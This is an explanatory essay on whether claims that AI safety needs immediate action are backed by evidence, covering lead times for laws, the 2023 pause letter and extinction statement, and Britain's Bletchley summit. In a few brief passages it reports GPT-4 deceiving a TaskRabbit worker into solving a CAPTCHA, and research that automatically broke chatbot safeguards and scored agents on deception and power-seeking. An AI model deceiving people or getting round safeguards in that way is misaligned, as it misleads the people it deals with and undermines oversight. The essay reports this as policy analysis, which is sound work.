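# Claims that AI safety needs immediate action: the evidence behind them and their effect on regulation

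## What an urgency claim asserts and what evidence it needs

An urgency claim is a statement that action must begin now or by a certain time, because later action would be worse or too late. Since 2023, scientists, technology companies, campaigners and politicians have made many such claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States have responded with summits, new agencies, laws and executive orders, and sometimes with postponement.

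The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a typical example. It launched on 22 September 2025 with support from more than 50 organisations and over 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, according to the OECD's AI policy site. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning limits that no AI developer or user may cross. They warned that AI would become harder to control in the coming years and that the chance to intervene would pass.

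A claim that AI safety needs immediate action combines four judgments about a harm: how likely it is, how severe it would be, how soon it would occur (its imminence), and how soon governments must start acting to prevent it (its urgency). Each needs its own evidence. Laboratory tests and records of past incidents bear on likelihood, estimates of damage on severity, and trends and forecasts on imminence. Evidence of urgency must also cover how long a measure takes to put in place and what would be lost by starting late. A test showing that a model has a dangerous ability may be excellent evidence of likelihood without establishing whether governments had to start at once or could safely have waited two years.

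### Imminence, urgency and lead time

A simple subtraction connects the two dates:

latest safe start = expected date of harm − lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision to act until the measure takes effect, and for legislation it can be long. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the draft of what became the EU's AI Act, appeared on 21 April 2021. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The stated reasons were that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. The lead time from the proposal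 to the first high-risk duties is therefore about six years and seven months. It is only three years and four months if counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, but the longer count applies to a government that has not yet drafted anything.

Suppose that in December 2026 analysts expect some harm in December 2033, and that only a law on the AI Act's timetable would prevent it. The latest safe start is May 2027, so lawmakers would have to begin within five months even though the harm is seven years away. If a regulator could achieve the same protection with an order that takes three months, the latest safe start would be September 2033, and nobody would need to hurry. Urgency depends on both the harm and the measure, so readers can't fully check a warning that doesn't name a measure.

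The subtraction can also give a date in the past. For a harm expected in December 2028, a law like the AI Act would have had to start in May 2022. That supports looking for a faster measure more than it supports beginning a slow law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes an argument of this form. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, while AI may need only a year or two more of its present growth to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If both figures are right, a statute on the usual schedule would arrive after the technology. The European record supports the figure for lead time. The figure for AI is an extrapolation, though from a decade-long trend, and it predicts when AI will have an ability, not when harm will follow, which might be at once, later or never. Anthropic also sells the kind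 of models that its proposed rules would cover, so it has an interest in what those rules require.

An expected date also leaves out how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose forecasters give a harm a 10% chance of arriving by the start of 2030 and a 50% chance by the start of 2040. Given the AI Act's lead time, a government that plans for the 50% date can start as late as June 2033, but one unwilling to accept the 10% risk should have started in June 2023. Which date to plan for depends on how severe the harm would be, so timing estimates alone are not enough to decide when to start.

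Climate scientists have put these quantities into one formula. In 2019 Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate Tipping Points*, defined an emergency as

E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of the harm, D the damage, τ the time needed to react and T the time left in which to intervene. The first two multiply to give risk, and the ratio τ/T is urgency. For the harm seven years off and the law that takes six years and seven months, the ratio is 0.94. Above 1, the reaction comes too late. The formula works better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument, since it goes on rating the emergency higher after the ratio passes 1, when the measure in question can no longer prevent the harm.

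Urgency claims can also support delaying regulation, as the EU's 2026 postponement shows. The old start date was close, so lawmakers had the amendment enter into force "as a matter of urgency" on the third day after publication, six days before companies would have had to comply.

### When waiting for evidence is better

The latest safe start date limits how long a government can wait, but it may still do better to wait for a while and learn more. An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better. A possible harm would cost 1,000 units and has a 5% chance of being real. A protective measure costs 20 units and halves any harm that has not yet occurred. Research will settle within a year whether the harm is real. If it is real, a fifth of it occurs during that year.

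| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 5% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Act now | 20 + 5% × 500 | 45 |
| Wait a year, then act only if the harm is real | 5% × (200 + 20 + 400) | 31 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, act anyway | 20 + 5% × (200 + 400) | 50 |

Waiting for the evidence is much cheaper than acting now or never acting, because in 95 cases out of 100 the government never has to pay for the measure. A campaigner who left out the option of waiting would call for immediate action, since acting now beats never acting. Waiting saves 19 on average (95% of 20), but it gives up the chance to prevent half of the harm that falls during the year. That preventable harm averages 5 if a fifth of all the harm falls in that year, and 25 if all of it does. Acting now is therefore better than waiting only if more than 76% (19/25) of the harm would fall in the year of waiting.

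That threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the harm has a 50% chance of being real, acting now is better when more than 4% of the harm would occur in the first year. If the chance stays at 5% but the loss would be 10,000, the threshold is 7.6%. Two people who agree on the evidence can therefore disagree about waiting because one is thinking of extinction and the other of faulty hiring software.

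The example also makes assumptions that favour waiting. It assumes that the evidence is conclusive, costs nothing and arrives on time. The last row of the table shows that if nothing is learned during the year, the whole advantage of having acted is lost. The example also assumes that the measure would cost the same and work as well a year later, and that it takes effect immediately. If it takes effect after a delay, the harm to count is whatever occurs during the extra year without protection, which may be some way in the future. The calculation also treats a loss of 1,000 as something that a society can absorb and average out, which is wrong for a harm that nobody survives. Evidence-based AI policy, the position that binding rules should wait until a risk meets a high standard of evidence, is most persuasive where these assumptions hold. The fight over California's AI bills centred on whether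 they do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, is a well-known critic of the assumption that a measure will work as well later. He argued in 1980 that societies can easily control a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution decades later, whole cities and industries depended on the car as it was.

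The dilemma can be used to argue for early rules, because a technology is harder to control later, or for waiting, because its risks are poorly understood at first. Amodei has made both arguments at different times. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's risks would take, so laws written then could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but don't set the level of safety they must reach. By 2026, Amodei judged that the risks had become visible and that binding rules were already late.

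Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose failures do little damage, and choosing courses that are easy to correct. These remedies suggest an option missing from the table of invented numbers. Suppose that a reporting rule adopted today would produce the conclusive evidence in six months, when only a tenth of the harm has occurred. The average cost would drop from 31 to 28.5, so the rule would be worth adopting if it cost less than 2.5, an eighth of the cost of the full measure. A government can believe both that it is too early for binding limits and that it is urgent to start collecting evidence.

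*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases that regulators know how to limit. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the hardest case, has a much better record than critics in the 1970s expected. The article puts projected radiation deaths among the public at about zero for both Three Mile Island and Fukushima. For Chernobyl it gives roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected from cancer, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. It attributes nuclear power's record to layers of backup equipment and to the small number of plants, which are run by technically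 competent organisations.

The article lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that societies handle badly. General-purpose AI fits that description closely. But only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in that respect the industry is more like nuclear power than cars. The article's optimism about regulation that lags behind and then catches up depends on the damage in the meantime being neither sudden nor irreversible. Many urgency claims about AI assert that the damage would be both sudden and irreversible, so they need evidence of irreversibility as well as danger.

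### A threat that is present before its harm

Evidence can show a danger before anyone is injured. American environmental law has had to distinguish danger from injury because contaminated soil may take decades to make anyone ill. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal statute on hazardous waste, lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). The owner of a Los Angeles restaurant found petroleum in the soil in 1988, spent $211,000 removing it under a county order, and three years later sued the land's previous owners for the money.

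The Court ruled unanimously against the restaurant's owner. It held that the statute offers no way to recover the cost of a past cleanup and covers only waste that is still dangerous when the suit begins. To explain the word "imminent", the Court adopted a lower court's reading that there must be "a threat which is present now", even if people feel its effects only later. The statute uses "imminent" to describe the endangerment, whereas the sense used above describes the harm. The statute therefore allows action against a harm that is not imminent in that sense, provided someone can prove that its cause already exists.

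The ruling interprets one statute and doesn't bind anyone who makes AI policy, but it helps in sorting evidence. A plaintiff with a soil sample can show a present threat. Someone who says that next year's AI models will help terrorists make a pathogen is predicting a threat, and has to defend that forecast before any question of harm comes up. Amodei's essay contains both kinds of claim. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, as proof that AI already poses serious cybersecurity risks, but states only a belief that biological risks may soon follow. The cybersecurity claim can be tested today, and a government could reasonably act on it while still gathering evidence about biological risks.

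### Securitization, threat framing and risk framing

Political scientists have studied the effects of urgent language separately from whether it is true. They use the term "securitization" for telling an audience that something it values faces a threat to its existence, and using that threat to justify powers beyond ordinary politics. In the standard theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, securitization succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the danger is real. Securitization involves urgency, but also the claim of an existential threat and a readiness to set normal rules aside. A call for an ordinary law to take effect sooner is urgent but lacks the other two elements.

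In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply securitization theory to the United States and distinguish threat framing from risk framing. Threat framing names an adversary or a direct danger and calls for exceptional action. Risk framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions within ordinary regulation. Both differ from normal politics, in which people weigh an issue against other priorities.

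The researchers analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the media (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using Atlas.ti, a program for marking up documents, they tagged passages with 30 codes, some taken from the theory and others added after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code occurred, alone and with others. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

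The contrast is sharpest between two official documents:

| Share of all codings | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that security bodies speak of threats and civilian departments speak of risks because their mandates differ. They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the government texts that speak of threats date from the first Trump administration, but they have too few documents to tell.

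The 25 texts are evidence that both framings exist in American debate and go with different kinds of proposal, but they cannot show how common each framing is in the debate as a whole. The researchers chose the texts themselves, long reports contribute more codings than short statements, and the article reports no check on whether a second coder would have coded the passages the same way. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the researchers counted a one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as threat framing, although it names no adversary and no exceptional measure. The study also examined wording, not its effects, so its conclusion that risk framing leads to more durable and cooperative policy rests on theory and on other cases. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has a stake in how governments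 treat such dangers.

Their points about policy are still useful. They argue that requiring developers to report their training and test results is ordinary regulation, like that of medicines and aircraft, and can be justified without claiming that survival is at stake. Government control of every AI system above some level of ability probably would need that claim. Threat framing also doesn't reliably produce caution. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI sooner. They think risk framing can also do harm by making people feel permanently insecure.

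### Four questions for each case

Every urgency claim about AI, whoever makes it, raises the same four questions: what deadline the speaker asserted, what evidence the speaker offered at the time, what governments did, and what has happened since.

Outcomes alone are a poor test of a warning about a small probability. If a warning correctly gives a harm a 5% chance of being real, the harm will still turn out to be unreal in about 95 of 100 such cases. A harm may also fail to arrive because a government acted. A fair judgement therefore needs to assess both what speakers knew and said when they set the deadline and, separately, how events turned out.

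## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In spring 2023, two short public texts brought warnings about advanced AI to a mass audience. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

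| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| When action must begin | Immediately | Not stated |
| Action requested | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if laboratories do not pause quickly | None specified |
| Evidence cited | 12 books and papers on AI risk, press interviews with two laboratory heads, two reports on GPT-4's abilities | None |
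| AI company heads who signed | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Connor Leahy (Conjecture) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Emad Mostaque |

### The letter's evidence about time

The letter's signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause by every important developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-made content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

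The letter cites evidence that AI could do serious harm, but very little evidence that the pause had to start in March 2023. The books and papers it cites address how likely and how severe the harm could be. The two reports on GPT-4, one from Microsoft researchers and one from OpenAI, come closest to showing that harm was imminent, because they document how capable models had become. To justify the timing, the letter quotes OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and adds, "That point is now." It doesn't estimate when harm would occur or how long the proposed institutions would take to build.

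The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added concrete cases on 31 March. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-discovery model could design biochemical weapons. In a test that OpenAI documented, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block bots. A person had also died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These cases are grounds for concern, but all three involved systems no more powerful than GPT-4, and the pause would not have applied to such systems. The cases support rules for existing systems at least as well as they support a halt to larger ones.

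In the same FAQ, the institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". At best, a pause delays the expected date of harm by the length of the pause, without making laws take effect any sooner. Six months is short compared with the more than six years between the proposal of the EU's AI Act in 2021 and the start of its high-risk duties, now set for December 2027. A pause could matter much more for a measure that can be adopted quickly, such as an agreement among a handful of companies, which the institute called its central hope.

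The letter also left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. The FAQ suggested judging this by the total computation used in a training run, which regulators could at least measure.

### A sentence without a deadline

The extinction statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it gives no date or probability. Someone can sign it whether they expect catastrophe in five years or in fifty. They may also sincerely consider the risk a global priority whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

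David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed making the extinction statement a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw wider agreement. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to a claim about timing when he said, "It's not too early to put guardrails in place." This is weaker than a claim of urgency because it doesn't assert that later action would be too late.

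The only evidence in the extinction statement was its list of signatories. They included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as people who wrote standard AI textbooks and the heads of three leading laboratories. No leader of Meta signed. The list is good evidence that fear of extinction was no longer a fringe view in the field, but it is little help in judging whether the fear was correct, because the signatories didn't give their reasons.

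### What the letter's signatories expected

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May. Some of the early signatures were fake. People had shared the letter online before its planned release, and pranksters signed it in other people's names until the institute improved its checks.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". But the signatories shared a belief that development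 was moving too fast. They wanted regulators and the public to notice, and some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful.

About a quarter of those contacted replied, and the students sought out people at MIT, so the results can't represent the roughly 30,000 signatories. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president and the letter's leading advocate, gave much the same account. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that the aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who signed, told a Senate hearing that he took the letter "spiritually not literally", as CIO Dive reported.

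So the demand for an "immediate" pause was more an expression of alarm than a plan, and the letter's failure to stop any training run is a poor measure of its success. Officials who took the demand literally were therefore considering a pause that many of its supporters didn't expect to happen.

### What followed, and what the texts can take credit for

No laboratory paused, and in September 2023 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Governments became much more active over the same months, and both organisations have claimed some of the credit.

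Responses to the extinction statement are easier to trace than responses to the pause letter, because the statement's wording is easy to recognise. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Reporters asked the White House press secretary about it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual address on the state of the Union. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year that ends by asking for donations, concludes that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders". The quotations show that leaders had read the sentence and were willing to repeat it, but not that any leader chose a different policy because of it. The most plausible example of such a policy is Britain's summit on AI safety that November.

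The institute pointed to two events in the week the pause letter was published. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited the letter when it urged governments to adopt UNESCO's ethical principles for AI faster. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases. The group's president had signed the letter, so the complaint was not an independent response.

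It is harder to tell whether the pause letter led to the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Tegmark has credited the letter with bringing about Senate hearings, and PBS introduced Marcus, one of the three witnesses, as someone who had called for the pause. But the best-known witness was Altman, whose company had made ChatGPT. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023) presents the senator's main worries as elections and company liability, which ChatGPT would have raised without the letter. The extinction statement can't have prompted the hearing, because it came out two weeks later.

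Several other measures were already under way:

- The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.
- China's rules on deepfakes, which require watermarks on AI-generated content, took effect on 10 January 2023, according to a timeline published by The Republic of Agora (2024). Watermarking was one of the letter's requests ten weeks later.
- By mid-May, as Axios (2023) reported, the White House had met AI executives and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had put forward ideas for legislation.
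- MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed further White House initiatives that began in May before the extinction statement appeared.

On 21 July seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which included testing models for dangerous abilities before release but did not require the companies to slow training. Meta was one of the seven, although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so supporting the statement was not a condition for joining. The commitments look more like a continuation of the White House's meetings with executives than a response to the letter or the statement.

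No one can know what would have happened in 2023 without the two texts, but the order of events suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 put AI on the political agenda, and that the texts changed what officials could say about it in public. Tegmark had said he wanted this kind of change. The effect is real but much smaller than causing the year's hearings and policies.

### The objection that industry warnings are self-interested

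Critics have long suspected that AI companies profit from their own warnings. A company that describes its technology as a possible threat to humanity is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. If the company asks for regulation, it may get rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, which economists call regulatory capture.

In May 2023, Sam Altman urged Congress to regulate AI and signed the extinction statement. That month he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned rules, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported, though he soon withdrew the threat. Someone can consistently favour regulation and oppose a particular law, but the episode suggested that OpenAI's support for regulation depended on the terms.

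*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) provides some systematic evidence of the same pattern. It examines 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. The companies presented risk as wide-ranging and urgent, called for regulation selectively, and relied heavily on their own internal committees. They spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for failures. The paper's close reading of language, informed by theories of power, can show that urgent warnings accompany a preference for companies governing themselves, but not that executives disbelieve what they say.

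The suspicion that such warnings are publicity has persisted. In June 2026 Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing fits the suspicion, but investors don't usually welcome news that a company may need to stop improving its main product.

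The objection applies more strongly to the extinction statement than to the letter. A warning is more believable when the speaker would lose something if people acted on it. The extinction statement asked for nothing, so company heads could sign it without giving anything up, and three of the most important ones did. The letter asked the leading laboratories to halt their most valuable work. None of those three heads is among its prominent signatories, although three DeepMind researchers are. Some people who signed the letter still stood to gain, because a freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have let competitors catch up. Elon Musk, one of its most famous signatories, announced a rival company, xAI, that July.

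Self-interest also cannot explain why many people with no AI product to sell signed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent academics, signed both the letter and the statement. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement just after leaving Google. Academics and campaigning organisations do have interests in funding and attention, but these are small compared with a stake in a frontier laboratory.

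A speaker's motive matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. A test result that outsiders can repeat is credible no matter who publishes it. The extinction statement offered only its signatories' names as support, without an argument, so a sceptical reader can reasonably disregard the executives and consider how much weight the other names carry, though the list is still impressive without them.

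### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful

The second objection is that the risks are real but the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that proposes slower development, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei writes that trying to fix such failures in advance was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so a year of delay is worth far more now.

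The argument is strong for research inside laboratories, but the comparison with bacteria is exaggerated. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety reports that its researchers found an automated way to break the safeguards of GPT-4 and three other leading systems. They also made models lie or tell the truth by controlling their internal workings, and built a test that scores AI agents on deception and power-seeking. Existing models therefore gave researchers something to study, but they did this work without a pause, so it is unclear how much another six months would have added.

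The letter also contains an answer to Amodei's question. Much of the extra time was meant for governments, which can appoint a regulator or start tracking computing power before any model can deceive people. In his own essay, Amodei gives time for public deliberation as a reason to slow down in 2026, and that reason also applied in 2023. His earlier argument against writing detailed duties in 2023 is weaker against auditors and reporting rules, which help identify the dangers.

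More fundamentally, the pause might have delayed very little. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time". The model came out in August 2025. If he was right, a halt from March to September 2023 would have interrupted few if any large training runs at OpenAI, the letter's main focus. Laboratories could also have kept buying chips and refining their methods, then trained a larger model as soon as the pause ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, complained that the letter didn't go far enough. He wanted an indefinite halt because he thought learning to control such systems might take decades.

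The best argument for a short pause is probably that it could have given companies practice in organizing one. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the models were. To make the pause public and verifiable, companies would have had to agree on how to measure a training run and whom to trust to check it. Those arrangements still didn't exist three years later, when 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. Six months in 2023 might have produced a first version of these arrangements, or only a failed negotiation.

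### What the authors and signatories have said since

When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published several signatories' assessments of the response in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Bengio praised lawmakers for their openness and asked them to keep moving quickly. Russell compared governments to people who had finally returned to the office and read an email announcing the arrival of aliens. Marcus was less impressed, seeing "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws and no major company committed to revealing its training data.

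The pause letter did not estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Tegmark first gave such estimates in his interview with Albergotti, where he cited a forecast of human-level AI by 2026 and said that some company leaders and researchers now spoke of one or two years. He admitted that he didn't know himself.

A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, no longer expected companies to restrain themselves. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) lists President Biden's executive order, the British summit and the AI Act as progress. But he argues that developers had sped up while lobbying against regulation, so safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

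In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in practically every field. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support. These conditions avoid the risk that a fixed pause will end before anyone has finished using it, but they also make this a larger demand than the original one, since they might never be met. Krueger, who had proposed the extinction statement's single sentence, has also become more explicit. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

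Critics also cite the years since the letter as evidence against it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, observed in June 2026 that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This doesn't refute the letter, which never predicted extinction or mass unemployment by 2026. But the letter also gave no date by which events should confirm its warning.

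Some signatories of the extinction statement have since made more specific requests. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed it in 2023. In 2026 both also signed the employees' statement, a request for the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Schulman added that laboratories should start designing these tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

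## Britain's turn to AI safety in 2023

When the pause letter was published, Rishi Sunak's government was leaving AI to existing regulators. Within about seven months, it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the first state institute for testing frontier models. It passed no law on those models, and neither of the two Labour prime ministers since has passed one.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

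The government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter. Although white papers set out government policy before legislation, this one proposed almost no legislation. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) calls this approach adaptable but points out that many regulators lacked the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out. The approach also left no regulator responsible for a general-purpose model itself.

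In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how the taskforce later became the institute. It did not start purely as a safety body. Ministers first announced it in mid-March, before the pause letter, and the government said in April that it would help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI.

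The government's language on AI changed in May. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement appeared six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) lists a House of Commons committee's interim report from August among the year's main developments. The committee asked for a narrow AI bill in the next legislative programme, but the King's Speech that set out the programme on 7 November did not include one.

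The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It had four main results:

- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- Leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments test models before release, as Tech Monitor reported.
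- Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.
- Governments backed a scientific review under Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### What ministers said about the time available

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak said that AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of it. But he called loss of control "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and set no deadline for regulation. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration similarly called a better understanding of the risks and of possible responses "especially urgent".

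The evidence the government published for the summit fits this modest claim fairly well. A security assessment covering the period to 2025 judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, described several scenarios for 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat and added that many experts thought one very unlikely. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* mentions another policy paper, which covered the safety processes that developers were starting to adopt.

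These papers were much more careful than the pause letter and openly reported disagreement among experts. They gave reasons to think serious harm was possible, but little reason to expect it by a particular date. This evidence is good support for hiring people to test models but weak support for emergency powers.

### Whether a sense of crisis changed the policy

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) examines British policy after the release of ChatGPT and its rivals, using methods of policy analysis that emphasise the role of ideas. Cheung argues that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. Cheung concludes that the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a form of power in its own right.

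This kind of analysis can show that officials took up the language of threat at about the time policy moved, but not what Britain would have done otherwise. The plan for a taskforce came before both of the 2023 texts, so framing AI as a threat didn't create it, but that framing probably helped turn a body meant partly to build AI into one that tests it. The extinction statement can have played only a small part in the decision to hold a summit, since Downing Street had discussed existential threats with the companies the week before. GPT-4's abilities and Sunak's wish to make Britain a centre of the AI industry could also explain these decisions, and an analysis of ideas can't easily separate their effects from those of the framing.

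The government kept the white paper's reliance on existing regulators but directed far more money to AI safety. By September 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute, it had allocated £10 million to improve existing regulators' abilities and £400 million to the AI Safety Institute up to the end of the decade.

Chatham House, a think tank on international affairs, treats framing as one of several factors that decide whether a crisis improves governance, along with factors such as authority to act, channels for coordination, and aligned incentives among the main parties. In 2023 a prime minister could set up an institute without Parliament's approval, and the companies were willing to cooperate with voluntary testing. A statute needs parliamentary time and imposes duties that companies may resist. This would explain why the same warnings led to an institute within months but had still not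 led to a statute three years later.

### The criticism that the summit was staged

Many campaigners and academics thought the government had invited too narrow a range of people to the summit. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) describes an open letter that the group coordinated with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress. More than 100 signatories asked for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice. Connected by Data also brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a series of events held around the summit, where they agreed on seven recommendations by the end of the week. The exercise showed that public deliberation could fit into the summit's timetable, although 11 people are too few to speak for the country.

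In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey explain why taking part may not be enough. Drawing on their own experience of AI consultations in Britain and Canada, they analyse policymaking as a performance with stages and assigned roles. They accept that consultations give experts a real opportunity, but find that hype and a sense of inevitability come to dominate them. The article is about consultations in general, so it helps explain the complaint about Bletchley but does not prove it.

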